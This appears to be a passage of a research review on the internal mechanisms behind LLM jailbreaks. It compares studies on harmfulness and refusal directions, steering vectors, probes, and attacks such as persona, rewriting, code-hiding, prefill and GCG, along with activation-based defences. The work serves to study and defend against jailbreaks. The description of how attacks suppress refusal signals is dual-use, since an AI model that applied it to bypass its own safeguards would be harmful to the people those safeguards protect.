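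Ball and colleagues concluded that suppression of harmfulness is "a central and predominantly shared mechanism" on almost all the models, but not the only one. The experiment more directly supports the narrower claim that the harmfulness component contributes much of the vectors' power to restore refusals. In the example above, v equals r − h, so subtracting v means subtracting r and adding h. Adding the harmfulness vector can make models refuse even harmless questions, so it is unsurprising that a jailbreak vector stops fewer jailbreaks without that component. The results do not show that each jailbreak succeeded by suppressing harmfulness, since pushing a model towards refusal could stop a jailbreak that had worked in some other way.

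A more direct test would add back only as much of the harmfulness component as each jailbreak had removed. If the model then refused again, the case that jailbreaks work by suppressing this component would be considerably stronger.

### Relying on a single direction

All these results depend on one harmfulness vector per model, extracted by one method. Ball and colleagues list this as a limitation because harmfulness may take up several dimensions of the activations. If it does, removing one direction leaves some harmfulness in the residual vectors, and harmfulness could still cause part of the effect credited to other mechanisms. The alternative vector has the same limitation because it is also a single direction from the same pairs of questions.

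A direction can also reflect an accidental difference between the two sets of prompts. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the researchers extracted a harm direction by the same difference of averages, measured at the last token of the instruction. In 71 of 75 training runs, which token came last explained how strongly a prompt registered along that direction, probably because 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. The researchers therefore did not use the harm direction as a comparison for the refusal direction.

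This error is less likely to affect Ball's vectors, because ChatGPT kept the structure of each question and the team measured activations at a tag that was the same in both versions. Subtler patterns in ChatGPT's rewordings could still have affected the average. Building a second vector from independently written pairs would show how much the results depend on those patterns.

The team also noted that other kinds of jailbreak, such as many-shot jailbreaking, might work differently. Many-shot jailbreaking fills a prompt with many made-up exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions.

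### How the authors' conclusion changed

In June 2024, Ball and her co-authors concluded that jailbreaks may succeed through diverse processes, although they had already found that jailbreak vectors transfer on Vicuna 13B. One reason to doubt a single mechanism was the weak link between perceived harmfulness and jailbreak success. The October revision extended the transfer result to four models and to tuned GCG suffixes. Its abstract raised the possibility that different jailbreaks "operate via a similar internal mechanism", and the authors called for further work on whether suppressing perceived harmfulness causes jailbreaks to succeed.

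The 2026 version adds the Llama tests and the happiness vector, which support its firmer conclusion but don't identify the mechanism. The argument for the mechanism relies mainly on the residual vectors. Their results are strongest on the Vicuna models, where the team had 13 jailbreak types to compare.

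## Later tests of whether jailbreaks share one mechanism

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* claims that different jailbreaks share a mechanism, and that this mechanism works largely by making the model represent requests as less harmful. Other researchers have since tested both claims with different methods, mostly on newer models.

### Predicting success on unfamiliar jailbreaks

If all jailbreaks caused the same decisive change inside a model, a detector trained to spot that change in some of them should also spot it in others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, using 10,800 attempts with 35 jailbreak methods. The figures here come from their 2025 revision. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt whether an attempt would succeed.

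Probes tested on jailbreak methods from their training data were over 80% accurate for two Llama models and Ministral 8B, and at least 70% accurate for Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Guessing would give 50%. The team then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful methods at a time and tested them on the tenth. Mean accuracy on the held-out method was typically under 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Ministral, which had no explicit safety training, was the exception, with consistently higher accuracy.

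A linear probe is a direction in the activations, so this result is evidence against the existence of a single direction that marks success in every jailbreak. Probes that could learn more complicated patterns also did poorly on held-out jailbreak methods. Kirch and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks exploit distinct features, and listed Ball's paper among those that had suggested otherwise. They added that universal features might still exist in a form their probes could not find.

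Part of the gap may have a simpler cause, which is that some methods work far more often than others. On Ministral, for example, AIM succeeded on more than 90% of prompts, while the median method succeeded on 26%. A probe that only recognised the method and learned how often it worked would do well on familiar jailbreaks, but would have no basis for predicting whether a new one would work. The team balanced successes and failures across its data as a whole, but this does not remove the differences between methods.

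### Why poor prediction and successful steering can both be true

Kirch used probes to separate successful jailbreak attempts from failed ones. Ball and colleagues tested whether subtracting a vector restores refusal, and their averages included requests where the jailbreak had failed.

Suppose every jailbreak attempt, failed or successful, lowers a refusal signal from 10 to 4. Success then depends on something specific to each jailbreak, such as whether the model can piece together a request split into fragments. The shared signal can't predict success, because it is 4 either way. A probe would learn the jailbreak-specific features, which would not help with a new jailbreak. Yet adding 6 back to the signal could restore refusal in every case.

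Kirch's team steered models with its probes, but only on 100 plain harmful requests. It never tested whether a probe trained on one jailbreak could stop another, so its experiments do not contradict Ball's transfer results. Steering with non-linear probes worked better than steering with linear ones, which the team took as a sign that linear methods miss much of what matters. But Kirch's team allowed only steering that left scores on the MMLU knowledge test about the same. Ball's team set no such limit, so its linear vectors may have worked partly because the steering was stronger.

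Restoring refusal may also be easier than breaking it. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) built a vector from the average difference between harmful prompts that got past a model's refusal and harmful prompts that did not. Subtracting it made the models refuse nearly all the successful prompts again, but adding it made them answer only 20 to 70% of the refused ones. Ball and colleagues saw a similar gap. Adding their jailbreak vectors produced harmful answers to between 27% and 93% of test requests, depending on the vector and the model, while adding a random vector never did so for more than 19%. Each vector therefore contains something that can defeat refusal. But if refusal is easy to restore, many different changes to the activations might stop a jailbreak. The fact that one jailbreak's vector works against another would then be weaker evidence that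 the two have a common cause.

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, argued for explaining each successful prompt separately rather than looking for one global explanation, and named Ball's paper as an example of the global approach. Their method, LOCA, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features that people can interpret. LOCA copies the value of one feature at one token from the plain request into the jailbroken prompt, choosing the change that should bring the model closest to its original refusal. It then recalculates and repeats. On a Llama model, about six changes restored refusal on average, whereas two earlier methods generally failed even after 20.

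LOCA produces a short list of changes for each prompt, but the lists may not differ between jailbreaks. If the same few features kept appearing, the results would support a shared mechanism.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

The claim about harmfulness depends on whether Ball's vector measures harmfulness or the decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent the two at different token positions. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with template tokens that chat software adds to mark the end of the user's turn.

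The informative cases were harmful requests that the models answered and harmless ones that they refused. Activations for the answered harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests at the end of the request, but closer to those for answered harmless requests at the end of the template. The refused harmless requests showed the opposite pattern. Activations at the end of the request therefore track harmfulness, while those at the end of the template track whether the model will refuse.

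Adding a direction from either position makes models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues could not distinguish the two directions by refusals alone. They appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

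This is good evidence that the directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged, because "No" can also begin a refusal. In an example that Zhao and colleagues presented at NeurIPS, adding the refusal direction produced "No" even for a plainly harmful request. They also reported a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2.

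Jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed strong for some of them. Zhao's team concluded that "certain jailbreak methods" work by reducing refusal without reversing the model's judgment of harm. This agrees with the earlier result in *Representation Engineering*.

### What this implies for Ball's measurements

Ball and colleagues took both their main harmfulness vector and their key measurements from a template token, where, according to Zhao, a model represents refusal. The vector contrasts harmful questions, most of which the models refuse, with harmless ones, most of which they presumably answer. It could therefore largely represent refusal.

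If so, a drop along it would mean little more than that the model had become less likely to refuse, which is true of any successful jailbreak. The residual vectors would also need reinterpreting, because removing a refusal component from a jailbreak vector would make it worse at restoring refusal, whether or not the jailbreak had hidden any harm.

Ball's team got similar results with its alternative vector, averaged over all tokens of the instruction, which makes it less likely that the results come only from a refusal signal at the end of the instruction. But the team still measured activations along this vector at that position, which Zhao's team associates with refusal.

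The choice of layer adds to the difficulty. *HARC* found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B are most alike around layer 12 and diverge in layers 20 to 28. Ball's team used layer 16 for models of this size, where the directions may still overlap. If they do, a vector for either one would also pick up some of the other.

### Three attacks with three different patterns

The *HARC* team read both signals in Llama 3.1 8B at layer 27, where they are easier to separate, and compared three attacks.

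| Attack | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Persona (the model plays an unrestricted character) | active | suppressed |
| Rewriting (another model rephrases the request) | suppressed | active |
| Code (the request hidden in a programming task) | suppressed | suppressed |

Only two of the three attacks fit Ball et al.'s account that jailbreaks make requests look less harmful to the model. The table has only one attack of each kind, so it shows that the patterns can differ, but not that other persona or rewriting attacks would behave like the ones tested.

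Under the rewriting attack, the model complied even though its refusal signal was active, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. Rewriting also changes the request itself, so the new version may be milder as well as better disguised.

The harmfulness signal came back while the model was writing its answer, after it had already begun to comply. Under the persona and rewriting attacks, both signals were then about as strong as in other harmful answers, and under the code attack they were moderately active.

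The team used these findings to train models in which the two signals rise together. For each harmful prompt, part of the training penalty is

penalty = max(0, m − h) + max(0, m − r)

Here h and r are the cosine similarities of the activations with the harmfulness and refusal directions, and m is the minimum the team wants both to reach. Suppose m is 0.5 and a prompt gives 0.6 for harmfulness but 0.1 for refusal. The penalty is 0 + 0.4, and training pushes the refusal signal up. A similar penalty applies while the model writes its answer, and the signs reverse for harmless prompts.

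Across four attacks, this training cut the average ASR by a factor of 4.67 on Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 on Qwen2.5 7B, and the models also refused fewer harmless requests. The training also directly teaches the models to refuse harmful requests, so the lower ASR alone does not show how much the coupling contributed.

### Harmful and harmless requests inside the same roleplay

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful request and put both into the same roleplay, a comparison that Ball's study lacks. Subtracting the average activations for one set from those for the other removes any effect the roleplay has on all prompts. The result therefore avoids the objection that any jailbreak would move activations away from those for plain harmful requests.

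They called the harmful-minus-harmless difference r without roleplay and d with it, and measured how much of the original difference survived:

score = (d · r) / (r · r)

A score of 1 means the difference is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means none of it remains in that direction. The team calculated the score separately over the tokens of the request and over the template tokens that introduce the answer.

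When roleplay turned a refusal into an answer, the score in late layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the answer. When the model still refused despite the roleplay, the score at the start of the answer was 0.26 to 0.30. These figures cover three models and one set of requests. For two of the models, the team also dropped a standard system message when it added the roleplay, which could have affected the results. Gemma 2 9B had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern.

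For roleplay, then, the drop that Ball's team saw at the end of the instruction is probably real, but it is better described as harm losing its influence on the answer than as the model failing to detect harm. The high scores at the request should be interpreted with some caution. The harmful and harmless versions contain different words, so some difference would remain at those tokens in any case. Instructions after the request also cannot affect the activations there, because these models process text from left to right.

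Chowdhury and colleagues also came close to directly testing the effect of adding back what a jailbreak removes. They restored the part of the difference between harmful and harmless activations that roleplay had erased at the start of the answer. With the best choice of layer and strength, the models refused every request. However, the team built and tested these edits on the same requests, so the result is exploratory.

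The team also tested a related edit on new requests, shifting the activations towards their average for prompts without the roleplay's fictional scenario. In the setting with no persona, harmful answers fell by 54.5 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and 71.7 in Gemma. But steering against the scenario also raised refusals of harmless requests, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. Steering along a direction can therefore control refusal without distinguishing between harmful and harmless requests. Ball's transfer tests used only harmful requests, so they don't show whether the steering also affects harmless ones.

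Different parts of one roleplay also worked through different parts of the model. In Llama, the scenario acted mainly through three attention heads in layer 15, while the closing instructions acted most strongly through the feed-forward network in layer 10. Both had weakened refusal by the time the answer began. Different types of jailbreak might likewise act through different parts of the model but produce a similar final state, which would explain why one vector can stop many of them while a probe trained on some fails on others.

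### An attack that leaves the prompt unchanged

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, usually an agreeable opening, and the model continues from there. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied this attack mainly on Qwen2.5 1.5B, where it cut refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The model processes the prompt before the inserted words, so the attack cannot alter any signal of harmfulness in the prompt. It therefore succeeds without the suppression that Ball's team measured. However, their collection of jailbreaks contains only changes to prompts, so it does not include this attack.

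Kwon's evidence suggests that the attack works mostly through ordinary text prediction. When he blocked attention from the early part of the answer to the inserted opening, refusal rose to 24%, compared with 1% when he blocked a similar amount of attention elsewhere. Blocking the same attention in a version of the model without safety training lowered the share of harmful continuations from 64% to 25%. This fits Wei and colleagues' explanation that an agreeable opening brings text prediction into conflict with safety.

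He then tried to restore refusal by adding a harm direction, with these results under the attack:

| What Kwon added | Refusal of harmful requests (%) | Refusal of harmless requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm direction at all tokens, best setting | 83 | 40 |
| Harm direction at all tokens, standard strength | 58 | 40 |
| Harm direction in the answer only, standard strength | 48 | 12 |
| Harm direction in the answer only, 1.5 times the strength | 74 | 28 |
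| Average difference between refusing and complying, early in the answer | 75 | 18 |

Adding the direction everywhere makes harmless prompts register as harmful too, which explains the 40% in the first two rows. The vector in the last row is similar to a jailbreak vector with its sign reversed. It is the model's average activations while refusing a plain request minus its average activations under the attack, measured during the answer instead of the prompt. A random vector of the same length restored no refusals. These results support Ball's general method and suggest that where researchers measure and add a vector strongly affects how the model responds to harmless requests.

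### Reading the signal instead of changing it

Kwon's probe on the prompt detected every attacked request in his main test, with no false alarms on ordinary harmless prompts. The attack could not affect the probe's score because it came after the point where the probe reads, but jailbreaks that change the prompt can still defeat the probe. The probe also flagged 12% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, and its average score fell from 0.97 to 0.49 on harmful requests worded in a different style.

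Zhao and colleagues built a similar detector, Latent Guard, from the harmfulness signal at the end of the request. Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of persuasion jailbreaks against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Meta's classifier Llama Guard 3. A jailbreak that hides the request's harmfulness at that position, as the rewriting attack did in *HARC*, would presumably be harder for Latent Guard to detect.

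Other defences look for signs of the jailbreak itself. Kumar and Ahuja describe JBShield as extracting a toxicity concept and a jailbreak concept from the activations, and steering the model when it detects an attack. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) proposes a detector that measures a prompt's cosine similarity with the refusal direction at every layer and flags prompts whose pattern across layers is unusual. GCG jailbreaks had a median distance from typical prompts of 7.1, compared with 2.7 for both plain harmful prompts and harmless ones. They would not stand out in this way if GCG only made harmful prompts resemble harmless ones.

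*Bleeding Pathways* introduces DeepAlign, a defence that steers the model's activations midway through its answer. DeepAlign reduced the success of nine attacks to almost zero and also reduced mistaken refusals. In Kwon's experiments, however, adding a harm direction to the second half of the answer restored only 6% of refusals. The two studies used different attacks and vectors, so they do not settle how late a defence can act.

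Ball has since worked on a related problem in AI agents that search the web. Yang, Padarha, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, found that training models to search made them less safe when a trigger prompted a search before they could refuse. The safety of their search queries fell by up to 69.6%. The team also found directions that control how safe the queries are, and added a training penalty for moving towards the harmful end. With only harmless training data, the penalty restored the models' earlier level of safety within 200 steps without reducing their accuracy.
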